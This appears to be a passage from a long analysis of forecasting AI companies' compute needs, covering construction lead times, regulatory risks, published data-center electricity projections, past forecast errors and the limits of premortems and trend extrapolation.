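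In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth makes such delays longer. A small company can rent chips immediately, but a very large one has to wait for new power plants and chip factories.

| What the company needs | Compute investment | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
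| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, so they fund one step, see what it earns and decide on the next. As the steps take longer, growth slows. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have had a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

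The weak point is the assumption that investors wait. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed for capacity in 2028 and beyond without first seeing what 2026 capacity would earn. Builders can also work faster than usual. Elon Musk's xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years was typical.

Still, the companies' plans imply slower growth. OpenAI's compute roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, but it would need to grow only 1.7-fold a year to reach 30 gigawatts in 2030. Anthropic's planned growth also slows after 2026. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the companies' computing power will grow somewhat faster than their power capacity.

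### Legal and political limits

Opponents of data centers were among the biggest winners in the US elections of November 2026, which gave Democrats control of Congress. Bloomberg found that the results would put half of proposed data centers under more scrutiny, according to Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman just renamed himself ‘Ram Altman’ in U.S. Midterms aftermath*. Local officials still have to turn election promises into zoning rules, permit conditions or refusals. These measures would mostly affect sites without permits, so they would reduce the compute companies obtain from about 2028 onward. A buyer can estimate its exposure by checking how much of its contracted capacity is on sites that already have permits and power.

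A government order about models can take effect within days. In June 2026 an export order made Anthropic disable models. Such an order stops the work those models were doing, even though customers still want it, but the company can use the chips for other models or for research. Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the third quarter, though more slowly, and the order may have been one of several reasons for the slower growth.

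A court could go further by halting work on the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported in November 2026 that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of those models. The case was only weeks old in early December. If the nonprofits won an order that survived appeal, the companies would need much less training compute as soon as it took effect, though customers could keep using existing models. The company in the premortem example would still owe rent on the 7 gigawatts it had ordered for training and research.

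AI companies have also proposed limits on themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for common safety standards and independent testing of the most advanced models, and Altman wrote that slowing down did not mean stopping. Newstream's *AI elita šlape na brzdu. Trhy znervózněly* reports that shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 13 percent in Tokyo, and that shares in the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix fell more than 4 percent. Investors reacted before any lab had changed an order, so even a proposal could make compute harder to finance.

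On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only when safeguards are adequate. They suggested using a model's loss as the measure, which Jared Kaplan criticized as incomplete and easy to game. The labs had not agreed on any limit by early December.

A limit of this kind could quickly lower the compute a company needs, because a lab can stop a training run on any day. The effect would grow while the limit stayed in place. At Forethought's estimated rate of algorithmic progress, training a model at the limit would take about a fifth as much compute after 18 months. But labs might use the spare chips for something else. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to slow AI, divides compute among customers, capability research and safety research. A limit on one leaves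 more compute for the other two.

### How slower compute growth would delay AI

A shortage of compute also affects later demand, because labs use compute to develop the models that attract new customers. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how much progress, measured by METR's time horizon, would slow.

Their model has two steps. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The algorithms, in turn, improve through experiments, which also need compute. If both kinds of compute grow at the same steady rate g, then after a short adjustment

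growth rate of time horizon = c·g

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of time horizons.

To test the first step, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used nearly the same algorithms for every size. Each tenfold increase in training compute made the time horizon roughly 2.8 times as long. The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and if that continues, a slowdown would cause longer delays.

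They then applied the formula to OpenAI's 2025 spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, models would reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and the slowdown would delay an 80 percent success rate by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

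The dates are already outdated. Up to 2025, OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. By November 2026, time horizons were growing tenfold a year, while OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold. At that pace, models' time horizons would go from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours in less than ten months. Halving the pace would add another ten months, rather than four years.

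The formula also assumes that researchers, human or AI, are never the limit on progress. If the growth of OpenAI's staff is added, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by 45 percent instead of 50. AI that does much of the research could make a larger difference, and the model rules out the possibility that such AI keeps speeding up progress without more chips.

*Agreements Have a Clock* allows for this. In its model the pace of progress depends on how much research compute a lab has, rather than on how fast that compute is growing:

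pace = research productivity × √(research compute)

Quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. Productivity rises tenfold as AI advances from automating coding to surpassing human experts in every scientific field. With compute doubling every six months, this advance takes about 18 months. The same equations give about 22 months if compute doubles once a year, and 31 months if research compute doesn't grow. The delays are shorter than in the other model because even a fixed stock of chips supports more research as the models running on it improve.

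These delays would reach customers' demand within a typical lead time. If research compute stopped growing today, AI in this model would be nearly six months behind schedule after 18 months. The company in the premortem example expects customers' need for compute to grow at 0.09 a month. If that need also fell nearly six months behind, the company would need 1.8 gigawatts for inference in June 2028 instead of 3. As with a plateau, customer use would probably slow later than AI progress did, so the true effect would be smaller.

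## Published ranges and how earlier demand forecasts turned out

The cone in the premortem example depends on a chosen growth rate and error. Planners can check such choices against the ranges that energy agencies, laboratories and banks publish, and against how earlier forecasts turned out. Most published ranges are for electricity use, since their main readers plan power plants and grids, and the usual unit is the terawatt-hour (TWh). A gigawatt of equipment running nonstop uses about 8.8 TWh a year.

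### The published ranges

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that the world's data centers used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024. Its Base Case projects 945 TWh in 2030 and about 1,200 TWh in 2035. The report also describes three alternatives for 2035. In the Lift-Off Case, customers adopt AI faster, chip makers and grids keep up, and data centers use more than 1,700 TWh. In the High Efficiency Case, demand for AI is the same as in the Base Case, but better software, chips and cooling hold electricity use to about 970 TWh. In the Headwinds Case, customers adopt AI slowly, companies struggle to profit from it, investors pull back, and local opposition and grid delays hold up construction. Electricity use then levels off at about 700 TWh.

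A year later, the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) left the Base Case almost unchanged at 950 TWh in 2030. The two lower cases also stayed about the same, but they now separate from the Base Case later because near-term investment is so strong. The Lift-Off Case moved closer to the Base Case until 2030 because shortages of memory and power equipment limit the pace of construction. In November 2026 the agency raised its central figure for 2030 to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

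Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecasts electricity use for US data centers only. Its researchers estimate how many servers and AI chips companies are likely to install, multiply by the power each one draws, and add the power used by cooling and other equipment. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts US use at 192 TWh in 2024 and forecasts 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843. For the low end, the researchers assume that companies install 15 percent fewer AI chips, that the chips last four years instead of five, and that training chips are busy 75 percent of the time instead of 80.

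*Powering AI*, published by the consulting firm McKinsey in July 2026, describes three scenarios for US power demand to 2035 but calls the path to 2030 "relatively certain", with demand at 121 gigawatts that year in all three. McKinsey counts the power that computing equipment needs, excluding cooling.

Goldman Sachs forecasts occupancy, the share of data center capacity in use. In the bank's *Is There Enough Data Center Capacity for AI?* (2025), occupancy peaks at about 93 percent in 2026 in the base case. ITPro's *Can data center supply keep up with AI demand?* reports that occupancy then falls to around 90 percent by 2028 and levels out. In the bank's three other scenarios, occupancy is eight percentage points below the base case if AI demand is 20 percent lower, four points below if companies spend less on ordinary cloud computing, and 17 points above if AI video becomes popular and new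 chips use more power than expected.

| Source | Unit and region | Horizon | Low | Central | High | Assumption behind the low case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 | TWh a year, world | 2035 | 700 | 1,200 | Over 1,700 | Slow adoption, weak returns, construction delays |
| IEA, 2026 update | TWh a year, world | 2030 (low case 2035) | About 700 | 950 | Closer to central than in 2025 | As in 2025 |
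| Smith and colleagues, 2026 | TWh a year, US | 2030 | 521 | 649 | 843 | Fewer AI chips, which wear out sooner |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Gigawatts of computing equipment, US | 2030 | About 121 | 121 | About 121 | Supply limits, regulation and public opposition |
| Goldman Sachs, as ITPro reports | Occupancy, data center market | 2030 | 82% | 90% | 107% | AI demand 20% lower |

### How low the low cases are

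Electricity use grows in all the low cases. It reaches 1.7 times its 2024 level in the Headwinds Case and, over five fewer years, 2.7 times in the Berkeley laboratory's low case. None of the forecasters gives a probability for its low case, so a planner can't treat any of these figures as a 10th percentile.

The Berkeley range covers uncertainty about equipment much more than uncertainty about demand. Smith and colleagues write that they do not model large departures from the current path, such as technological breakthroughs, shifts in market conditions or changes in regulation, which excludes nearly everything on a premortem list. The low case is unlikely within their model because it uses the lowest value for every input. But a modest fall in AI use could reduce demand more than all of those inputs combined.

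McKinsey has reason to draw a single line to 2030, since companies have announced the projects, published their spending plans and secured places in grid queues. But Goldman Sachs found that only about 72 percent of data centers scheduled to open within the next four quarters did so on time, and that projects scheduled further ahead are less reliable. McKinsey expects about 84 of the 121 gigawatts to be new. If 72 percent of that opened in time, the total in 2030 would be about 97 gigawatts.

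Goldman Sachs' low case, a 20 percent cut in AI demand, lowers occupancy from 90 to 82 percent. If supply stays the same, total demand falls by only 9 percent, which implies that AI accounts for about 44 percent of all demand. On the same assumptions, if every AI company fell 72 percent short, like the company in the premortem example at its 10th percentile, occupancy would be about 61 percent.

The Headwinds Case comes closest to a real low end. In the IEA's Base Case, AI-focused data centers use about 465 TWh in 2030, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and all other data centers use about 485 TWh. If the 2030 total were 700 TWh instead and the other data centers grew as projected, AI-focused data centers would use only 215 TWh, less than half their Base Case figure. If the other data centers didn't grow at all, AI-focused ones would use about 365 TWh. Total demand could therefore appear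 to be growing slowly while AI demand fell far short of the Base Case.

Even then, the amount of work AI does would keep growing, because newer equipment does more with the same electricity. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. A planner who orders power capacity can use the electricity range directly, but one who orders chips or sells tokens has to adjust it for these efficiency gains.

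Forecasters also disagree by more than their own ranges suggest. According to Smith and colleagues, the IEA's 2025 report put US data center electricity use in 2030 at about 430 TWh, well below the low end of the Berkeley range. The two organizations use similar methods and differ mainly in how many chips they expect companies to install. The Belfer Center cites projections for 2030 that run from about 200 to more than 1,000 TWh.

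Several forecasters have recently raised their figures. *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought* (Marshall, 2025) reports that BloombergNEF, a research firm, raised its forecast of US data center demand in 2035 from 78 to 106 gigawatts within months. The new figure was still below several other forecasts, according to Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025). McKinsey's earlier estimate for 2030 was 80 gigawatts, according to Latitude Media's *Europe is squarely in its AI load growth era*, though it may not have measured exactly the same thing as the 121-gigawatt figure.

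EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, expects data centers to use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity in 2030. That range, from EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), is 60 percent higher than in its previous scenarios. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* reports that the lowest scenario assumes most data centers under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning will be running by 2030. A low case like this is more useful than a percentage taken off the central one, because anyone can check it by counting how many of those data centers are running.

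A single AI company should expect a wider cone than any of these. It can lose customers to rivals, and it has no equivalent of the ordinary computing that accounts for about half of the electricity in the IEA's figures. The Berkeley laboratory's low case is 80 percent of its central case, compared with 28 percent for the example company.

### Forecasts that were too high

In the 1970s and 1980s, US electric utilities expected demand to grow by about 7 percent a year, but it grew by 3 to 4 percent. *Data Centers*, by Energy Bad Boys, attributes the error to "assumption drag," a term from a paper by the consulting firm E3. Forecasters kept their old assumptions while the economy slowed, industry changed, and customers used less energy because prices had quadrupled. Utilities abandoned many coal and nuclear plants halfway through construction and opened others that weren't needed. The losses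 came to hundreds of billions of dollars.

An error of a few percentage points in annual growth had such a large effect because power plants take so long to build. Over ten years, 7 percent annual growth nearly doubles demand, while 3.5 percent raises it by 41 percent. A utility that planned for 7 percent and got 3.5 percent would need 28 percent less capacity than it had planned. Over 18 months, the same error would have made its demand forecast only 5 percent too high.

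Telecom companies made a much larger error in the late 1990s. Executives at the network operator WorldCom said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and a 1998 report by the US Department of Commerce repeated the figure. Doubling every 100 days is growth of about 12.5-fold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated at the time that traffic had grown at roughly that pace in 1995 and 1996 but had since slowed to doubling about once a year. After two years, a network built for the faster rate would have had capacity for about 157 times the original traffic, while traffic growing at the slower rate would have only quadrupled.

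Companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber, and many, including WorldCom in 2002, went bankrupt when the traffic didn't come. Engineers had meanwhile learned to send many more signals through each fiber, which made the surplus worse. McKinsey points out that unused fiber could serve only one purpose, whereas a power plant built for data centers can supply other customers. A surplus AI chip is somewhere in between, because companies can use it for research but its value falls as newer chips arrive.

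In a 2020 paper in *Science*, Eric Masanet and colleagues counted the equipment in the world's data centers and found that electricity use had risen only 6 percent between 2010 and 2018, from 194 to 205 TWh, while the amount of computing had risen about 6.5-fold. Analysts who instead assumed that electricity use would rise along with computing had expected it to at least double over the 2010s.

Servers became more efficient and used less power when idle, software let one machine do the work of several, and companies moved their computing from small server rooms to very large data centers with better cooling. These analysts were right about the demand for computing but made a mistake in converting it into electricity use. A planner who increased a compute budget in line with revenue would make a similar mistake.

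### Forecasts that were too low or expected spare capacity

Efficiency gains then led forecasters to underestimate demand. In 2016 the Berkeley laboratory expected US data center electricity use to stay nearly flat through 2020. At the time, AI servers used about 2 percent of all server energy, according to The Star's *US data-center power use could nearly triple by 2028, DOE-backed report says* (2024). From 2017, companies installed so many AI servers that the sector's electricity use more than doubled in six years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Center Power Play* (2026) reports that data centers' share of US electricity rose from 1.9 percent in 2018 to 4.4 percent in 2023.

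The laboratory's method worked well for equipment that was already common, but it provided little information about a type of server that was still rare. Anyone who concluded from the 2010s that efficiency always cancels growth would have forecast the 2020s badly.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, examined how long the growth of training compute could continue. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. From 2012 to 2018, the compute used for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or about 11.5-fold a year. They extended this line and priced it at what Google charged for its chips:

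| Date | Cost of the largest training run, if the trend continued | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo program, at the same share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | More than US national output | |

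If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the last date would come only 11 months later. Chip supply set a similar limit, because by the end of 2025 one training run would have needed every AI chip in every data center for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might have broken already.

They were right that growth in training compute would slow. Their trend line projected a training run of about a million petaFLOPS-days, or just under 10²⁶ operations, at the end of 2021. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used about that much or less. Growth slowed to around fivefold a year, which still multiplies training compute 625 times in four years.

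Their advice has held up less well. They expected future progress to rely much more on better algorithms and specialized applications, and urged governments to prioritize talent over compute. A chip buyer who inferred weaker demand from this would have ordered far too little. They compared training costs with the costs of government science projects, which earn no revenue, but AI companies soon had paying customers and could borrow against future sales. They also counted only the final training run, which now uses a small part of an AI company's compute, so total demand could keep rising steeply even after the largest runs fell behind the trend.

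In September 2024, researchers at the BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's think tank, and the research group Exponential View predicted that compute would be plentiful for years. In *GenAI’s Impact on Computing Power*, Azhar, Candelon and colleagues (2024) used a scenario meant to challenge that prediction, with high demand and moderate supply. They still estimated that running generative AI models would take only about 34 percent of the world's data center AI compute in 2028. They advised companies to prepare for compute to become many times cheaper, and repeated the advice that November in the *Fortune* article *How your business can make the most of abundant computing power*.

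The model multiplied the number of users by usage per user and by compute per use, like the three-factor model of inference demand. By 2028, 20 percent of the world's small and medium-sized businesses and 30 percent of large ones would use generative AI heavily. Each of their employees would use 10,000 tokens a day at first and more later, and would also have one agent at work using 500,000 tokens a day in 2025 and 2 million in 2028. The average prompt would run through 5 trillion parameters, compared with about 277 billion for GPT-4.

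It is too early to check the forecast for 2028, but the predicted path there looks wrong. Chip rental prices rose in 2026, and Anthropic ran short of compute. By then, BCG itself was telling companies to manage rising compute costs as a financial risk, according to IADS's *Is AI computing power becoming a commodity?* (2026). Slow supply growth doesn't explain the higher prices and the shortage. Azhar and colleagues expected compute to be growing by about 150 percent a year at the end of 2025, and the world's AI compute roughly tripled that year, or 200 percent growth.

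The largest omission in their forecast was compute for training and research. They expected inference to account for most of generative AI's computing, and their 34 percent covers only inference. If the whole industry, like Anthropic, used less than a third of its compute to serve customers, inference at 34 percent of supply would imply total demand above 100 percent of supply, with the paper's other assumptions unchanged. The industry probably does less research per customer than Anthropic does, but even a much smaller research share would use up most of the spare supply.

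The averages also hid the heaviest users. In October 2026, Ramp's top 1 percent of firms spent $10,200 per employee. At $10 per million tokens, that buys about 33 million tokens a day for each employee, 16 times what the paper assumed for an agent in 2028. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee, enough for only about 53,000 tokens a day. These figures are rough because actual token prices vary a lot. An assumption can be too high for a typical firm and still be too low for the few firms that create most of the demand.

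Participants in forecasting tournaments also underestimated AI progress, though they were predicting what models could do rather than how much compute people would need. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems in June 2022. They expected about 13 percent, and the best model scored 50. In a 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

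Many of these forecasters were skilled at questions about politics and economics, where assuming that little will change often works. Anyone who used their median to predict compute demand would probably have expected too little use, since new abilities bring new customers. But a model can improve faster than demand for chips grows, so these results are weaker evidence about compute than the BCG case.

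### Whether a premortem would have found the cause

Since a premortem relies on what people in the room already know, its chances would have differed a great deal from case to case.

| Forecast | Main cause of the error | Could a premortem have named it? |
|---|---|---|
| US electricity demand grows 7% a year | Higher energy prices and a slower economy | Hard before the 1973 oil crisis, easy afterwards |
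| Internet traffic doubles every 100 days | People extended a brief burst without checking | Yes, since network engineers could measure the traffic |
| Data center electricity use at least doubles in the 2010s | Efficiency gains | Yes, since engineers were already making them |
| US data center electricity use stays flat after 2016 | Rapid growth of AI servers | Possibly, as a small but growing category |
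| Compute becomes less important to AI progress | Revenue paid for more compute, and companies found new uses for it | The revenue, yes; the new training methods, probably not |
| Compute stays abundant to 2028 | The model left out training and research, and averages hid heavy users | Yes, if someone from an AI lab had taken part |
| AI improves slowly at mathematics | New training methods and larger models worked better than expected | Only as a general possibility |

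To anticipate the errors in the last four forecasts, people would have had to imagine demand or progress much higher than expected. A premortem limited to why a company bought too many chips would have missed these causes, so the second half of Klein's "Double-Barreled" version is essential.

These verdicts are also generous, because the cause is easy to see once the outcome is known. A real team in 1998 would have listed dozens of reasons, and "the traffic figure is out of date" might not have stood out. Naming a cause is also easier than giving it enough weight. Azhar and colleagues listed what could break their forecast: a boom in consumer demand, disruption to the chip supply chain and, most important in their view, a shortage of energy. They also mentioned high-bandwidth memory as a supply limit, but they still concluded that compute would be plentiful. Shortages of memory and power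 equipment did become serious. A premortem would have helped people plan only if it had led the forecasters to change the 34 percent, or at least put a wide range around it.

### Choosing cases without choosing the answer

People who expect an AI bust can cite the fiber glut and the abandoned nuclear plants, while those who expect a shortage can cite the BCG paper and the mathematics forecasts. These cases are famous partly because the errors were so large. Averaging those errors would show a planner how wrong notorious forecasts tend to be, but would be of little use in estimating the error in the next ordinary forecast.

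Less dramatic forecasts have been more accurate. The IEA expected data center electricity use to grow by about 17 percent in 2025, and it did. In 2024 the Berkeley laboratory predicted that US data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028 (Smith, 2025, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*). Its latest central estimate for that year is 464 TWh, near the middle of the range. Both figures are forecasts by the same laboratory, so the range can't be checked against actual use until data for 2028 are available.

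The details behind that agreement were less stable. Smith and colleagues report that the market researchers they rely on have cut their forecast of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, because companies are buying fewer but more powerful chips, while expected chip revenue has risen. The electricity total held up despite the cut in chip numbers, which is another reason to forecast in gigawatts before converting to chips.

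Few governments require data centers to report their electricity use, so even the IEA's figures for past years are estimates. Smith and colleagues lowered their figures for earlier years after new data showed that companies had installed fewer chips in 2023 and 2024 than the researchers had thought. The Belfer Center cites a review of 258 estimates of data center energy use that found systematic defects in their methods. The data may therefore be too imprecise to distinguish a forecast that misses by 10 percent from an accurate one.

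A fairer test would choose its cases by a rule set before anyone looked up what happened. A company that orders 18 months ahead might take every forecast of data center power or AI chip sales that a few named organizations have published since 2015, and score each one 18 months after publication. This would exclude the utilities' ten-year plans, in which small errors in growth had time to become large, and include dozens of forgotten forecasts. The planner could then compare the spread of errors with the width of the company's own cone. The test would still have few independent cases, because forecasters buy the same market research and often repeat its mistakes.

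## Where these methods fail when trends are steep

Most of the forecasts in a test like that would be about things that grow more slowly than an AI company's compute demand. When demand grows severalfold in a year, both cones and premortems fail in ways that may not show up in a record of ordinary forecasts.

### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series that grew exponentially and asked them to continue each one by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the answers to be less than a tenth of the correct value, and the errors were larger for steeper series. This tendency to underestimate exponential growth is known as exponential growth bias. In 2009 the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found that households that underestimated compound interest more also borrowed more and saved less.

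The bias can produce a low case with no cause behind it. The company in the premortem example runs 2 gigawatts and expects its need to grow at 0.09 a month. Someone who simply adds the first month's increase 18 times gets 5.4 gigawatts instead of 10. That person would think an order for 10 was almost twice as large as needed, and that a need of less than 3 was fairly likely. At 0.20 a month, the same mistake gives a fivefold increase instead of a 37-fold one.

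In Sozai's transcript, Krishna Rao recalls that when Anthropic had about $1 billion of run-rate revenue, its investors said it could not possibly keep growing so fast. They cited "laws of physics" and how long businesses had taken to adopt cloud computing. Revenue then grew ninefold in a year. Slow adoption was a specific cause that the investors could have investigated. The appeal to physics meant only that growth has to slow eventually, which is true but doesn't help predict when.

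A planner can correct for the bias by calculating the growth rate that a forecast requires. For example, Anthropic expects revenue of $190 to $200 billion in 2028. To get there from its October 2026 run-rate revenue of $81 billion, it needs to grow only about 1.7-fold a year, though the forecast sounds extravagant next to the $4.6 billion it earned in 2025. The planner should do this calculation for the group, because Wagenaar and Sagaria found that explaining exponential growth to people beforehand did not improve their answers.

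The calculation can't show whether growth will continue. Anthropic warns in its own filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026).

### How likely is a break in the trend?

A planner who has put aside the feeling that growth must slow still needs some estimate of the chance that it will. Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for events with little history, gives one. It starts by treating every possible chance p of a break in a given quarter as equally likely. After n quarters without a break, high values of p look less plausible, and each value gets a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over these weights gives

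chance of no break in the next m quarters = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

According to FRED Blog, the share of businesses paying for AI has risen steadily since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, 16 quarters ago. With n = 16 past quarters and m = 8 future quarters, the chance of no break in the trend over the next two years is 17/25, so the chance of at least one is 8/25, or 32 percent.

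Counting in months instead of quarters gives 33 percent, and counting in years gives 29 percent, so the unit of time hardly matters. The choice of trend and the definition of a break affect the result much more.

| Trend | Quarters observed | Breaks so far | Chance of a break in the next eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms paying for AI, since ChatGPT | 16 | 0 | 32% |
| The same, if the pause in autumn 2025 was a break | 16 | 1 | 55% |
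| Model capability, since the first reasoning models | 9 | 0 | 44% |
| US electricity demand, in the 20 years before the 1973 oil crisis | 80 | 0 | 9% |

The rule failed badly for electricity demand, shown in the last row. Demand had grown by about 7 percent a year for two decades, so the rule gave a low chance of a break just before one happened. The rule assumes the chance of a break is the same every quarter. But growth uses up money, power and potential customers, so the chance probably rises as a steep trend approaches the limits of what is available.

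A break doesn't necessarily put demand at the low end, either. In the premortem example, planned growth takes the company from 2 gigawatts to 3 in four and a half months. Even if a break stopped growth permanently, the company would need less than 3 gigawatts in June 2028 only if the break came within those months. After 16 quarters without a break, the rule gives about an 8 percent chance of that. Most breaks are milder, so the actual chance of reaching the low end this way is smaller, unless demand falls after the break.

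The rule works best as a check. Before looking up any data, the planning team defines a break, such as two quarters in a row with less than half the planned growth. It then tries several trends, say from 10 to 50 percent, and sees whether the order changes. If it does, the rule isn't enough, and the team needs evidence about specific causes.

### Exercises go out of date

Rao named three causes on May 13, 2026, after Patrick O'Shaughnessy asked him to imagine looking back from a year later. Nobody can score them fully until May 2027, but there is already evidence on all three.

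Growth in spending slowed, as expected under slow diffusion, but use kept growing quickly. Businesses on Ramp spent 42 percent more on tokens in July, then only 1.5 percent more across August and September, according to Freedom Bunker. In October their AI spending rose 1.65 percent while the average price of a million tokens fell 21 percent, Kharazian found. If all that spending had gone on tokens, customers would have used about 29 percent more of them that month. Some of the fall in price may come from customers choosing smaller models, so their use of compute probably rose by less. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year also rose, from about 950 to 11,900 in 12 months, according to Ehsan.

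Models did not stop improving, as METR's time horizons show.

Anthropic's position at the frontier weakened and then seems to have recovered. By May it had overtaken OpenAI among Ramp's businesses, with 41 percent to OpenAI's 39. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI was catching up and firms were switching easily according to performance, price and data rules. In September, spending on Anthropic's tokens fell 13 percent on Ramp. After the release of Opus 5.5, thezvi judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic again had the best models, at least until OpenAI's next release. The share of Ramp's businesses paying SpaceX for AI also rose, from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in October.

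So two of Rao's three causes appeared in some form within six months. But there is no sign that Anthropic needed less compute than it had expected. Between May and October it signed or enlarged several deals with SpaceX, with terms running into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. These purchases are only partial evidence of need, since a company orders for the demand it expects. Rao's list also omitted falling prices, which were a major reason revenue slowed.

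Anyone who repeated the exercise would have reached different conclusions in different months. The May figure below comes from Fortune (2026) and the July figure from The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's run-rate revenue | Growth since the previous row, annualized |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | $47 billion | |
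| End of July | $65 billion | 7-fold |
| September 30 | $71 billion | 1.7-fold |
| October 31 | $81 billion | 4.9-fold |

A team meeting on October 1 would have seen strong evidence for the low end. Thezvi quotes a man who had bet that Anthropic's run-rate revenue would not grow tenfold in 2026. He had considered the bet lost, but after the third quarter he gave himself a 30 percent chance of winning. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that by mid-October investors had cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion. If those forecasts were for run-rate revenue, Anthropic passed that figure within about two weeks.

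The obvious remedy is to put a date on every exercise and repeat it when a major fact changes. But frequent repetition leads people to respond to noise, such as one slow August or one strong October. A buyer who cut an 18-month order on October 1 could not easily have restored it in November. The team can update its estimates every month but should require more than one month's evidence before changing an order.

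### Shared information and incentives

People inside an AI company see its sales, unreleased models and contracts before anyone else. But they also see the same dashboards and often own the same shares, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If the errors in ten forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average of all ten is about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasts.

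Their incentives also depend on the audience. Rao gave three reasons in a public interview, while Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages of risks, nearly a third of the document, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies selling shares have good reason to disclose every risk, since investors may sue over an omission. The prospectus does include causes that Rao did not mention, such as the risk that cloud providers that resell Claude could favor their own competing models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But a planner can't judge how likely a risk is from its place in the list.

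Critics also share sources and incentives. Much of the evidence for slowing demand in 2026 comes from Ramp, including the figures in Begeek, FRED Blog and Freedom Bunker. Because all three articles rely on data from the same company's customers, they amount to roughly one piece of evidence. Ramp also sells software for controlling expenses, so it benefits from alarm about AI budgets. That doesn't make its data wrong, and Kharazian has reported the rise in token use as well as the stall in spending.

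One way to test strong opinions is to ask for odds. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of AI companies, said there was not "a chance in hell" that Anthropic would meet its projections. Thezvi replied that he would bet against anyone who offered odds to match that certainty. A company can similarly score the probabilities its planners write down before a premortem. It can also invite someone who has different information and loses money if the company overbuys, such as a lender or a customer's purchasing manager.

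These remedies work slowly at the low end because one-in-ten events happen too rarely to show within a few years who judges them well. Outsiders also can't see unreleased models, which gave insiders an advantage when growth exceeded expectations. Dario Amodei had as much reason as anyone to be optimistic about Anthropic's revenue, and his forecasts were better than his finance chief's.

### Paid-for compute gets used

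Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage," as thezvi quotes from the prospectus. A company with such commitments saves almost nothing by leaving a chip idle, so its researchers run experiments they would otherwise have skipped, and its managers raise customers' usage limits or give away credits. Weak demand is hard to see because these uses keep the chips busy.

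Suppose the company in the example receives its 10 gigawatts and uses them all, but would have chosen only 6 at market prices. A planner who treats usage as a measure of need and projects the same growth for another 18 months will order 50 gigawatts instead of 30.

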